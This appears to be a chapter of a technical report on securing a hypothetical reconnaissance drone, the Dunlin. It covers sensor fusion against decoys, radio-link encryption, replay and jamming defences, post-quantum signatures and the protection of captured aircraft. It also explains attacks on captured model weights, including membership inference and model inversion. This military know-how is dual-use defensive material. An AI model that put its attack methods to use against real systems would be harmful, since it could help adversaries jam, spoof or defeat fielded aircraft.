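A second kind of sensor gives the aircraft another source of data when it detects that the first may be unreliable. Paint that deceives a camera usually does little to hide a warm engine from a thermal sensor. Suppose a patch hides a truck from the Dunlin's camera on 90 per cent of passes, and the thermal sensor misses it on 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the truck on 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, of passes.

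If a system reports a truck whenever either its camera or its thermal sensor detects one, it also reports the false detections of both. If the camera makes two false reports an hour and the thermal sensor makes three, the system could make five. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most of the false reports, but an opponent could then hide a truck by fooling one of them. The better rule depends on how the report will be used. A unit might search an area again after a single detection but require both sensors to agree before it fires.

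The comparison works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. A heated decoy can fool both the camera and the thermal sensor, and neither corrects a false satellite position. The Dunlin should therefore store the result from each sensor and from the navigation check separately, not only a combined score. Analysts could then see that the camera had clearly detected two trucks but that the barn was mapped 800 metres from the reported position.

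An opponent can also exploit this caution. If every disagreement makes the aircraft withhold its report, a few cheap decoys or false signals could stop it reporting anything. The aircraft can instead send the observation with a warning and leave the decision to an operator. For when the radio link fails, the aircraft needs a rule loaded before take-off. A reconnaissance drone can keep recording and mark the doubtful results, while an armed drone should hold fire.

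## Protecting data on radio links that may be jammed

An operator can question a Dunlin's doubtful report or call off its search only while the radio link works. Inside Defense reported that US joint doctrine calls the links to drones "more critical" than those to crewed aircraft, because a drone has no pilot to take over if the link fails.

A message on such a link should meet four requirements. The opponent should not be able to read it, the receiver should be able to tell who sent it, a recording of it transmitted later should have no effect, and it has to arrive. Engineers use different methods for each requirement, so a link that meets one may not meet the others.

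### The drone video intercepted in Iraq

In December 2008, American forces captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained video from US drones, and in July 2009 they found more on other laptops. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the militants had used cheap programs such as SkyGrabber. One of SkyGrabber's developers told the Journal that it was meant to intercept music, photos and video that other people download, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

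The militants could watch the video but, as far as officials knew, could not control the aircraft. Schneier explains in *Intercepting Predator Video* that the control channel had always been encrypted. Its users were airmen at bases in the United States, where handing out keys was fairly simple. The video went to soldiers of several nationalities in the field, many without security clearances, and each would have needed a key.

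Schneier guessed that leaving the video unencrypted had been the right decision, because a soldier who lost the picture over a missing key was in more danger than one whose enemy saw random clips of it. That argument is reasonable for insurgents with a laptop but weaker for an army that can act on the video within minutes. If the drone uses a learned detector, the enemy can also learn what its model recognises from the objects its camera lingers on.

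The Pentagon had begun to act before the newspaper report. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Imagery Transmitted by Airborne Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Control Communications* (2011) cites a memorandum on encrypting drone links from April 2009, eight months before the report. The 2011 instruction required encryption for both imagery and control links, and required armed drones to use equipment certified by the NSA to its Type 1 standard for their control links.

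Refitting the aircraft took much longer. Stars and Stripes' *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* reports that more than half of the Predators and Reapers were still sending unencrypted video in 2012, and that the target for finishing the fleet was 2014. *UAV video remains free to download* (2012) attributes the delay to the weight of the encryption boxes, which often meant removing other equipment. Both articles rely on the same Wired report, so they are not independent sources.

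The 2011 instruction exempted drones under 20 pounds from encryption until officials judged it technically and financially feasible for them. In the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), the defence secretary rescinded policies that had slowed the purchase of small drones and wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". In interim guidance, the Department of the Army (2026) accepted that buying networked small drones quickly would increase cybersecurity risk. Under this guidance, drones of up to 55 pounds need no security authorisation if they and their controllers stay off military networks. Commanders must still protect the data the drones store and transmit, but the guidance does not specify how. It also excludes drones that collect intelligence, so it might not cover a Dunlin.

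In Ukraine, infantry now routinely intercept drone video. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (2025) describes a device that picks up analogue drone video from up to 4 kilometres away and displays it, so that soldiers can see whose drone it is and where it is heading. In June 2026 the manufacturer offered a version that feeds large screens in dugouts, according to BlueBird Tech's *Our Company’s Drone Detector Now Features Video Output* (2026). The demand for such detectors suggests that most drones do not encrypt their video.

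Such video can also reveal how a drone's software behaves. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a recording that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian attack drone. The recording shows the drone losing its signal several times and reveals how its target-lock system works, which is useful to anyone designing a jammer or a decoy.

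### Encryption, authentication and counters

Many links encrypt a message by using the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flipping each message bit where the stream has a 1. The receiver uses the same key to generate the same stream and flips those bits back. To a listener without the key, the encrypted message looks random.

Encryption of this kind does not stop an opponent who lacks the key from changing the message. Suppose an order tells the Dunlin to fly at 200 metres. In binary, 200 is 11001000. If the stream is 01010110, the aircraft's owner transmits 10011110. An opponent can block that transmission and send a copy with the first bit flipped, 00011110. The Dunlin decrypts this to 01001000, or 72, and descends to 72 metres.

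A message authentication code prevents this. The sender calculates a short tag, typically 16 bytes, from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If even one bit of the message has changed, the tags will almost certainly differ. An opponent without the key has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing a 16-byte tag. Common forms of AES encryption produce the tag as they encrypt, so a designer has little reason to leave it out.

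A valid tag stays valid, however, so an opponent who records the order "return to base" on Monday can transmit it again on Tuesday and the tag will still match. Senders therefore number their messages and include the number when they calculate the tag. If the Dunlin has already accepted message 530, it rejects a recording of message 512. The aircraft accepts gaps in the numbering, so the method works on a link that loses messages.

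The counter must never restart under the same key. If the aircraft's computer restarts in flight and sets the counter back to 1, it will accept recordings of old messages. Reusing counter values also weakens the encryption, because two messages encrypted with the same keystream reveal which of their bits differ. The simplest remedies are to load a new key for every flight and to save the counter where a restart cannot erase it.

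Counters also don't protect against delayed orders. A jammer can block an order, record it, and play it back 20 minutes later. If the Dunlin has received nothing newer, it will accept the order because the number is still fresh and the tag is correct. Orders therefore also need an expiry time, which the aircraft checks against its own clock. It should not take the time from satellites alone, because a spoofer could set the clock back and make an expired order valid again. Even a cheap clock with an error of ten parts per million drifts only 36 milliseconds an hour.

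### Getting a message past a jammer

These measures don't help if a message never arrives, and often the opponent only wants to block messages. An engineer quoted in GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* explained that Russian forces jam Ukrainian attack drones to fill the pilot's screen with static, not to take over the drones.

In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver jump between channels in an order they calculate from a shared secret. A jammer that does not know the order has to spread its power over all the channels or guess which one is in use. Suppose the jammer is ten times closer to the aircraft than the ground station is, so its signal arrives 100 times stronger. If the link hops over 100 channels and the jammer covers them all, only a hundredth of its power falls on the channel in use. The two signals are then equally strong, which is still too much interference for a fast link.

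The jammer may do better by concentrating on 20 of the channels, which blocks a fifth of the hops completely. If the sender repeats each piece of a message on three different hops, all three fail only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³), but the link carries only a third as much data. A more sophisticated jammer listens for each hop and follows it. If it needs 0.2 milliseconds to react, it can still block most of each hop at 1,000 hops a second, but at 10,000 the sender has moved on before the jammer starts.

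With spreading, the sender instead uses a secret code to stretch a slow message over a wide band, and the receiver uses the same code to gather it back together. The protection is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. With 10 megahertz of bandwidth, a link at 1 megabit per second gains a factor of 10, which is too little against a jammer 100 times stronger than the signal. At 1 kilobit per second, the link gains a factor of 10,000 and ends up 100 times stronger than the jammer. A link like the Dunlin's may therefore survive jamming at a thousandth of its normal speed, which makes it important to keep messages short.

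A directional antenna concentrates transmission and reception in one direction. If the ground station's antenna sends 100 times as much power towards the aircraft, it cancels the jammer's distance advantage without slowing the link. A directional antenna on the aircraft could also reduce the jamming it receives, unless the jammer is in line with the station. However, at 1 gigahertz, even an antenna a metre across has a beam about 20 degrees wide, and a ground station has room for an antenna that size but a small drone does not.

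A jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, so one close to the Dunlin can easily block orders to it but may be too far from the ground station to block its reports. Software that stops sending whenever acknowledgements fail to arrive will hold back reports that could have got through.

Some drones avoid the problem by not using radio. Ifri (2026) describes attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect and which leaves no radio signature. The cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to control. Russian versions fly 10 to 25 kilometres, and some reports mention 65. A Dunlin at 30 metres a second covers 108 kilometres in an hour, so a cable would not suit it well. Equipping an aircraft with several kinds of link is more practical. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone, the RD-8, that can reportedly use ordinary radio, Starlink satellites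 or mobile networks. An opponent has to block all of them to cut the aircraft off, but each extra network also gives the opponent another way to find or attack it.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

A listener in one place can find only the direction of an encrypted transmission. Two receivers some distance apart can locate the aircraft where their bearings cross. A 2-degree error at 30 kilometres shifts the estimated position by about a kilometre, but the estimate is still accurate enough to send an interceptor to look.

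The timing and length of messages can also reveal that the aircraft has found something. The Dunlin adds a 40-kilobyte picture to each report, which takes about a third of a second to send at the normal link rate. If a listener hears a burst of that length just after the aircraft passes a wood, the aircraft has probably found the vehicles there, and their crews can move. The aircraft could hide the pattern by sending meaningless data at a constant rate, but transmitting all the time would make it easier to locate.

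Low-probability-of-intercept signals are hard to notice. A spread signal can be weaker than the background noise. When 1 kilobit per second is spread over 10 megahertz, the receiver can recover a message clearly at a thousandth of the noise power, while a listener without the code sees almost nothing. But a listener ten times closer than the intended receiver gets 100 times the power and can detect the signal by averaging for long enough.

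The alternative is to transmit rarely. An industry representative quoted in the trade feature *Artificial Intelligence* points out that an aircraft is less likely to be detected if it processes its data on board and transmits in short bursts. The text of a Dunlin's report takes 1.6 milliseconds to send at full speed. The two approaches conflict, because sending the same text at the slow, spread rate makes the signal faint but takes 1.6 seconds.

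| Method | Hides content | Proves the sender | Stops replay | Gets through jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Authentication tag | No | Yes, to holders of the key | No | No |
| Message counter | No | No | Yes, if a tag covers it | No |
| Frequency hopping | Only from simple receivers | No | No | Partly |
| Directional antenna | Only outside the beam | No | No | Partly |
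| Spread, low-power signal | Only until someone works out the code | No | No | Partly |

A link therefore needs several of these protections at once. Encryption, a tag and a counter add only about 20 to 30 bytes to a message. Resisting jamming is a much greater burden because it requires a lower data rate, more spectrum or a larger antenna.

### The price of a quantum-resistant signature

Anyone who can check an authentication tag has the key needed to forge one. If all 30 Dunlins used the same key to check orders, an enemy who captured one could send false orders to the rest. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the aircraft carry only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature.

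A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures in common use today. The replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* defines in three strengths. Its signatures are much longer:

| Addition to a 200-byte report | Size | Extra time at 9,600 bits per second | Extra time at the Dunlin's jammed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
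| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2.0 seconds | 19 seconds |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 2.8 seconds | 26 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 3.9 seconds | 37 seconds |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, so sending it at 9,600 bits per second takes 4,627 × 8 / 9,600 = 3.86 seconds. The report itself takes 0.17 seconds, so signing it makes the transmission 24 times as long. Comparing ML-DSA-87 with a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature is slightly unfair, because ML-DSA-87 is the strongest version and the elliptic-curve signature is closer in strength to ML-DSA-44, the weakest. An ML-DSA-44 signature still takes two seconds to send.

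Longer messages are also more likely to fail. If interference corrupts one bit in 10,000 at random and the link does not correct errors, a report arrives intact 84 per cent of the time with a 16-byte tag, but 2 per cent of the time with an ML-DSA-87 signature. Error correction and resending make delivery more likely but use more of the link's capacity.

A receiver without the sender's public key also needs the sender's certificate. With ML-DSA-87, the certificate contains a 2,592-byte key and a 4,627-byte signature from the certificate authority, which together add six seconds. The technician can avoid this delay by loading the public keys before take-off.

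A signature adds little transmission time when it covers a large file. A new signal classifier of 2 megabytes takes about 28 minutes to send at 9,600 bits per second, and one ML-DSA-87 signature adds 3.9 seconds, or 0.2 per cent. If the owner instead split the file into 10,000 messages of 200 bytes and signed each one, the signatures would add almost 11 hours. With a single signature, however, the aircraft cannot verify anything until the whole file has arrived. Each piece of the file should therefore carry its own short tag so that the aircraft can discard damaged pieces and request them again. The signature shows who released the update but not whether the classifier works, so the owner still has to test it before release.

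Software usually signs a hash of a large file, and NIST requires that hash to be as strong as the signature. ML-DSA-87 needs a hash of at least 64 bytes. An engineer who reused the archive's 32-byte SHA-256 hashes would use the longest ML-DSA signature without getting its full strength.

The IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that an opponent can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists, but can forge a signature only while somebody still trusts the key. Nobody is believed to have such a computer yet. A quantum-resistant signature therefore adds almost nothing to a truck report that matters for an hour, but a public key built into an aircraft that will fly for 20 years needs to be quantum-resistant from the start. The risk to recorded traffic comes mainly from using older methods to agree on keys over the air. If the technician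 loads AES-256 keys by cable, the opponent has no key exchange to record.

For the Dunlin, it makes sense to put tags on reports and short orders, and quantum-resistant signatures on software, libraries and mission plans. Smaller signatures may eventually change this. Encryption Consulting says FN-DSA's signatures are roughly four to six times smaller than ML-DSA's, but advises using FN-DSA only for testing until NIST completes the standard.

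### Flying without contact

An aircraft that cannot reach its owner has to rely on what the technician loaded, including its keys, because it may be unable to request new ones. Under the 2011 American instruction, the NSA and the regional commands decide case by case how long a drone's keys remain valid. If a Dunlin can fly for three hours, keys that expire after five hours allow for a late take-off or a slow return. Keys valid for a month would save work, but anyone who extracted them could use them for up to a month.

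Key expiry matters most when an aircraft disappears. The ground station can delete the lost aircraft's keys within seconds, but other aircraft that are out of contact will not receive the update. If one Dunlin comes down an hour after its five-hour keys were loaded, another with no link to the ground could keep accepting messages from the lost aircraft for four more hours.

How much an opponent gains from a lost aircraft depends on which aircraft share keys. If a fleet of 30 shares one key, the owner would have to replace it on all 29 remaining aircraft, including those it cannot reach. Giving each pair of aircraft its own key keeps every link between the remaining aircraft secure. This takes 435 keys, but each aircraft carries only 29 of them, less than a kilobyte in total.

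The owner also has to decide when to treat a silent aircraft as lost. A server that trains models can sensibly suspend any participant that drops out, because training can wait. On a reconnaissance link, the same rule would let a jammer cut off healthy aircraft for the rest of their flights by blocking them for a few minutes. As a compromise, the owner can keep accepting reports from an aircraft that has been silent, but mark them as doubtful and send the aircraft no new keys or libraries until a technician has inspected it.

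While the link is down, the aircraft stores its reports. Forty reports from a 40-minute outage contain 8,000 bytes of text, which take about a minute to send at the jammed rate. Their pictures total 1.6 megabytes and would take more than three and a half hours, so the text should go first. The part of each report that the tag protects needs to include the time of the observation. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 27 kilometres away after 40 minutes, and an operator who thought the report was new would search the wrong place.

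The aircraft's own information goes out of date in the same way. One workable rule is to let permissions expire but keep prohibitions in force until a valid order cancels them. If the Dunlin has clearance to cross a friendly unit's airspace until 14:20, it must stay out after that unless it receives an extension, but it must keep following an instruction to avoid a village. The aircraft can still record and fly home using old data, because these actions do little harm if the data are wrong.

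This rule cannot cover a prohibition that the aircraft never received. If civilians move into the barn during the outage, jamming blocks the warning, and the aircraft cannot detect that a warning is missing. This is a strong reason to prevent an armed drone from attacking on an old clearance, even if its detector is working perfectly.

Some designers accept the risk of leaving out the control link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined Russian V2U drones found onboard computers for recognising objects and making decisions, but none of the components an operator would need for control. A jammer has no control link to block on such a drone, but nobody can call the drone back. CSIS notes that Russia has continued to use the V2U despite civilian casualties.

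### Large models on the ground or small ones on board

The best AI models need computers far larger than a small drone can carry. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, explains that a drone can either use a large model over a link, which an enemy can jam or exploit, or run a smaller, less capable model on board.

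A model with 30 billion weights at one byte each would take 30 gigabytes, about 1,100 times as much as the Dunlin's two models together. If the Dunlin sent a remote model one 40-kilobyte picture a second, it would use about a third of its normal link, but a jammed link would be too slow. Transmitting constantly would also help direction finders locate the aircraft, and one attack on the ground computer could affect every drone that relied on it. However, the weights would stay out of the opponent's reach, and the owner could correct the model at once for the whole fleet.

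An aircraft with a model on board can keep working without radio contact. But its mistakes go uncorrected during that time, updates have to reach each aircraft separately, and an enemy may recover the model's weights from any aircraft that crashes.

GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two. The Dunlin could use its small detector to find trucks and send doubtful pictures to a larger model on the ground whenever the link worked. Jamming would then block only the larger model's check. The owner would have to test the detector on its own, since jamming is most likely where the opponent has something to hide.

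Fast links would not make large models suitable for every drone task. According to GovAI, the models are too slow for many tasks and have not yet proven reliable in changing conditions. If current trends continue, GovAI expects it will be at least one to three years before most drones can carry models as capable as today's best. This forecast does not cover speed or performance in combat, which GovAI treats as separate problems.

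Leading American AI companies may also refuse to put their models on drones in combat zones, because an enemy could steal the weights. GovAI warns that developers may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the best of these are Chinese. With an open-weight model, the company need not worry about theft, but an enemy who works out which model a drone uses can download it and look for weaknesses before the drone takes off.

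## What an opponent can learn from a captured aircraft

Anyone who flies cheap drones over enemy territory will lose some of them. If a Dunlin has a 2 per cent chance of not returning from each flight, its unit will lose an average of two aircraft in 100 flights, and the chance of losing none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. Attack drones do not come back. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made attack drone, in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). If 1 in 100 of them failed to explode, Russia had about 100 nearly complete aircraft to examine.

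The owner therefore has to decide before take-off which data it can accept losing with the aircraft. *The Hidden Risk of Attritable Systems*, a page by Curtiss-Wright, which sells encrypted storage, lists the data at risk as sensor feeds, targeting data, route histories, command records and mission plans. The list leaves out emitter libraries and model weights, which probably stay useful to an opponent the longest.

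### What a Dunlin carries

The table ranks the data on a Dunlin by how long an opponent could use it. The times are rough estimates and assume the owner does not react to the loss.

| Data | Amount | Useful for | What the captor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitter library | 400 entries | Months to years | Which radars and modes the owner can name |
| Model weights | 27 megabytes | Months | A copy of both models to test and attack |
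| Lost-link rule in the mission plan | A few lines | Weeks to months | How the aircraft behaves under jamming |
| Launch site, from the flight log | One pair of coordinates | Days | Somewhere to aim artillery |
| Recordings | Up to 13.5 gigabytes of video | Hours to days | What the owner has seen |
| Link keys | Under 1 kilobyte | Up to five hours | The ability to send false messages |

A file's size is a poor guide to how useful it is to an opponent. Three hours of video takes up 500 times as much storage as the two models, but most of it shows the opponent's own territory. From this footage, the opponent learns that the aircraft's owner has found the trucks beside the barn, and can move them. The first few minutes of video may be more useful because they show the launch site and the people working there.

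For example, if a technician loads the keys at 10:00, the Dunlin comes down at 12:30, and enemy soldiers reach it at 13:30, they have an hour and a half to use the link keys, which expire at 15:00. If they send the wreck to a workshop that needs two days to read its storage, the keys will have expired by then and the trucks will probably have moved. The launch site may still be in use, and the library and the weights will have lost almost none of their value.

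Delaying the captor by two days therefore protects the keys and much of the value of the recordings, but does little for the library or the weights. The owner has to protect those for months or replace them. Replacing the weights may not be enough, because a model retrained on mostly the same recordings is likely to share some of the old model's weaknesses.

Link keys do not fit neatly into the ranking, because expired ones can still decrypt messages that the opponent recorded earlier in the flight.

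### The RQ-170

The best-known capture of an American drone happened before small aircraft carried learned models. In December 2011, Iran announced that it had taken an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance aircraft. NATO's force in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over the west of the country (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan*, 2011). Iranian television then showed a largely intact drone. A former US official confirmed that it was an RQ-170 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AP source*, 2011). Officials told ABC News that the aircraft had been on a CIA mission (Martinez, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, 2011).

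The cause of the loss remains disputed, and Iran and the United States each had an obvious reason to prefer their own account. Iran claimed to have brought the drone down with an electronic attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US officials rejected that claim and unofficially blamed a malfunction.

A year later, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a commander in the Revolutionary Guard, said that Iran had accessed all the encrypted information on board, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He added that the data showed the aircraft had not been spying on Iranian nuclear sites, although the Associated Press had described surveillance of those sites as the RQ-170's purpose. No independent examiner has confirmed that Iran decrypted anything. Iran later built aircraft that resemble the RQ-170, but it could have copied the shape without reading the stored data.

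The owner of a captured aircraft can't find out what the captor has read, so it has to plan as if the captor has read everything. It can also try to destroy the wreck. The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* (2011) reports that the United States considered this, but nobody is likely to risk a crew to destroy a Dunlin.

### AI drones recovered in Ukraine

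Russia and Ukraine have examined many of each other's AI-equipped drones since 2025, and the published findings are mostly about hardware. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U attack drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, a single satellite navigation module, and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The analysts assumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

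The modem would have allowed remote control, but in April 2026 CSIS, a Washington think tank, described V2Us that had no parts for it. Russia may have changed the design between the two examinations or built more than one version, so one wreck is weak evidence about a whole fleet. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, adds that such a computer lets a drone pick its own targets only if the developers have trained its models well, which the hardware does not show.

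Russian analysts faced the same problem with the Bumblebee, a Ukrainian-flown quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A New York Times article, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, describes two Russian reports from spring 2025. In one, analysts working from a damaged Bumblebee praised its chips, concluded that it could fly in complete radio silence, and assumed that it descended from NASA's Mars helicopter. In the other, which ran to 49 pages, analysts criticised the drone's weather resistance but found no effective countermeasure.

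The longer report drew on a photograph, posted on Reddit, of a broken Bumblebee found in rubbish from a Michigan National Guard facility. The analyst took it as a sign of an American connection. An owner can evidently lose an aircraft without flying it near the enemy, so broken drones need to be wiped just as old laptops do.

Bumblebee's developers also used data from combat flights to update its software frequently. Updates shorten the useful life of captured software if they change the parts an opponent has learned to exploit.

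Russia has had far more Hornets to study. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) uses Russian analyses of debris to describe the drone's cameras, antennas, navigation receiver and radio bands. Most Russian drone detectors did not cover those bands, and examining captured parts helps to close such gaps. The Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, but the Russians evidently still collected plenty of parts.

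Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet without getting the software that makes it effective. The article does not explain whether the drone had erased the software, encrypted it or lost it in the crash, so it is poor evidence that any particular protection worked.

Ukrainian investigators learned much more from the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Some failed to explode and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the computers from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted. The investigators could view the terrain pictures loaded for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the software would attack. The software had reportedly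 been trained to recognise propane tanks.

A defender can use the pictures to work out where such drones fly, and the list of categories to decide what to hide or imitate. These accounts all rely on one New York Times investigation, whose findings about the software come from the Ukrainian side. However, The Insider reports that the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks, and that Nvidia confirmed the type from the photographs. None of the accounts mentions anyone running the recovered model to see what it missed, though that would be an obvious next step.

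Encryption could have hidden the pictures and the code, but not the parts. CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems and found that American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors. According to The Insider, markings on a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile dated the module to March 2025, so Russia obtained it after the West had restricted such exports.

### Encrypted storage and secure boot

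With encryption at rest, the aircraft encrypts everything it writes to storage and decrypts it when a program needs it. Someone who removes the storage chip finds only random-looking bytes. But the aircraft needs a key to decrypt the data, and if it keeps the key on the same chip, the encryption gives very little protection.

Designers therefore put the key in a separate security chip, or in a protected part of the main processor. The chip decrypts data on request but never hands over the key. A captor could still replace the aircraft's software with a program that asks the chip to decrypt everything. Secure boot is meant to prevent this:

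1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware.
2. That program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software, using a public key that is also fixed in the hardware.
3. If the signature is valid, the processor runs that software, which checks the next piece in the same way.
4. The security chip unlocks the storage only after every check has passed.

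Secure boot keeps out altered software, but an old version with a known fault is still correctly signed, so the processor also has to reject versions below a certain number. That makes a bad update harder to roll back, so the owner should reissue the older models under a new version number.

If a Dunlin can restart without help in mid-air, it can also do so on a captor's workbench, where it will pass every check and unlock its storage. To prevent this, the technician can load part of the key before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The captor's restart then fails, but a restart in flight fails too. A reasonable compromise is to let the flight-control software start on its own and lock only the models, the library and the recordings. After a restart in the air, the Dunlin could still fly home, though it would no longer recognise anything.

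Recordings can be protected better because the aircraft rarely needs to read them back. The Dunlin encrypts each file with a new key, encrypts that key with the ground station's public key, and deletes the original. Only the ground station has the private key needed to decrypt the files, so even a captor in full control of the running aircraft can't read earlier ones. The Dunlin would need to keep a small readable store for reports it has not yet sent, but the pictures from a 40-minute outage take up only 1.6 megabytes.

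This method does not work for the models or the library, because the aircraft has to read both throughout the flight.

### Tamper detection and erasure

Tamper sensors detect signs of interference, such as an opened case or an abnormal voltage, and trigger erasure. Overwriting 13.5 gigabytes of data at 100 megabytes a second takes more than two minutes, and flash storage can keep old copies in places that ordinary software can't reach. Erasing a 32-byte encryption key instead takes well under a second and makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. This works only if the aircraft encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the key survives elsewhere.

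A crash may disconnect the battery before the software can erase the keys. Keys in memory that needs constant power disappear anyway, although some kinds of memory keep their contents for a short time. A key in permanent storage remains until it is erased, so the designer can add a capacitor to power the erasure. A capacitor of 1,000 microfarads charged to 5 volts holds ½ × 0.001 × 5², or 0.0125 joules. If the security chip draws 0.1 watts for the 10 milliseconds it needs to erase the key, it uses 0.001 joules, so the reserve is ample.

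**The computer keeps running.** A Dunlin that glides into a soft field may stay powered for an hour with both models decrypted in memory. Storage encryption no longer protects the models. Some processors encrypt their memory, which makes it harder to read from outside. Keeping the keys in the security chip protects the keys but not the data already decrypted. The main remedy is to shut down quickly. The aircraft can erase its keys once it has been still for a few minutes away from home, and a timer can trigger the erasure if the aircraft never detects the landing.

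**A false alarm wipes a healthy aircraft.** In 1,000 flights with a 2 per cent loss rate, 20 aircraft are lost. A single tamper sensor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wipe about 10 healthy ones. If the software waits for two unrelated warning signs, each with the same false-alarm rate, the expected number of healthy aircraft wiped falls to about 0.1. But if each sign appears in 95 per cent of real losses, both appear in only about 90 per cent, so the keys would remain on about two of the 20 lost aircraft.

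An opponent can also cause false alarms deliberately. If the Dunlin erased its keys whenever it lost its link, a jammer could disable the whole fleet without shooting at it. A spoofer could do the same if the rule relied only on satellite position. Airspeed, motor activity and the case sensors are safer triggers because they are much harder to affect from a distance. The technician should also carry a spare copy of the mission files, so that a false alarm on the ground causes a delay of minutes rather than a day.

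Explosive self-destruction protects the hardware design as well as the data. It also endangers technicians and anyone who finds a drone whose charge did not go off.

### What the weights reveal

If these protections fail, the captor has working copies of both models and can use them to prepare attacks. The easiest method, which needs no mathematics, is to photograph its own vehicles from the air, run the pictures through the image detector and note which vehicles are missed. Testing 50 types of vehicle with 20 views of each would take only 1,000 pictures. If the detector rarely recognised one type of launcher, the captor could leave launchers of that type in the open with less risk of detection.

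A captor can test the aircraft's signal classifier by playing it a wartime radar mode. If the classifier confidently identifies the mode, the owner has probably recorded it or something very similar. Removing the class names from the model file gives little protection, since the captor can work them out by showing the model known objects.

An attacker who has a recording can also use the captured weights to try to determine whether it was in the training set. This is called **membership inference**. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so an unusually small error is a clue. But some recordings are easy for any model, so the better attacks train many comparison models, some with the recording and some without, and check which group the captured model resembles.

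*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) used this approach on CIFAR-10 and identified 8.4 per cent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer pictures in each of its 100 classes, it identified 27.6 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. If an opponent achieved the CIFAR-10 rates on 10,000 recordings, of which 100 had been in the training set, it would flag about 8 of those 100 and 10 others, so more than half of the flagged recordings would be false alarms.

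Membership inference is a limited threat to the Dunlin, because the opponent must already have the recording it wants to test for, or something very close to it. It may have one if it intercepted unencrypted video. It also knows what its own bait transmitters sent, so it could use the method to get a hint about whether the bait reached the training set.

**Model inversion** starts from the model and constructs an input. For a class k, a program searches for the picture x that makes

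f_k(x; w) − λ·R(x)

as large as possible. Here f_k is the model's score for the class, R measures how unnatural the picture looks, and λ sets how much that matters. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model this way.

In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical member of the class looks like that person. The Dunlin's class "truck" covers thousands of vehicles, so inversion would probably produce a vague truck shape that matched no particular photograph. A class based on a few pictures of one secret vehicle would be at greater risk.

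### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy places on leaks about a single recording has an exact definition. Training involves random choices, so the same recordings can produce different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one recording, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

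Adding or removing one recording can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. (This ε is unrelated to the share of poisoned recordings.) Engineers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how much each recording can affect each weight change and then adding random noise.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent can identify at most e^ε × 0.1 per cent of the training recordings. With ε = 1, that is 0.27 per cent, but with ε = 8 the formula gives 298 per cent, which is no limit. The noise may still defeat practical attacks at ε = 8, but the owner would be relying on experiments rather than the guarantee.

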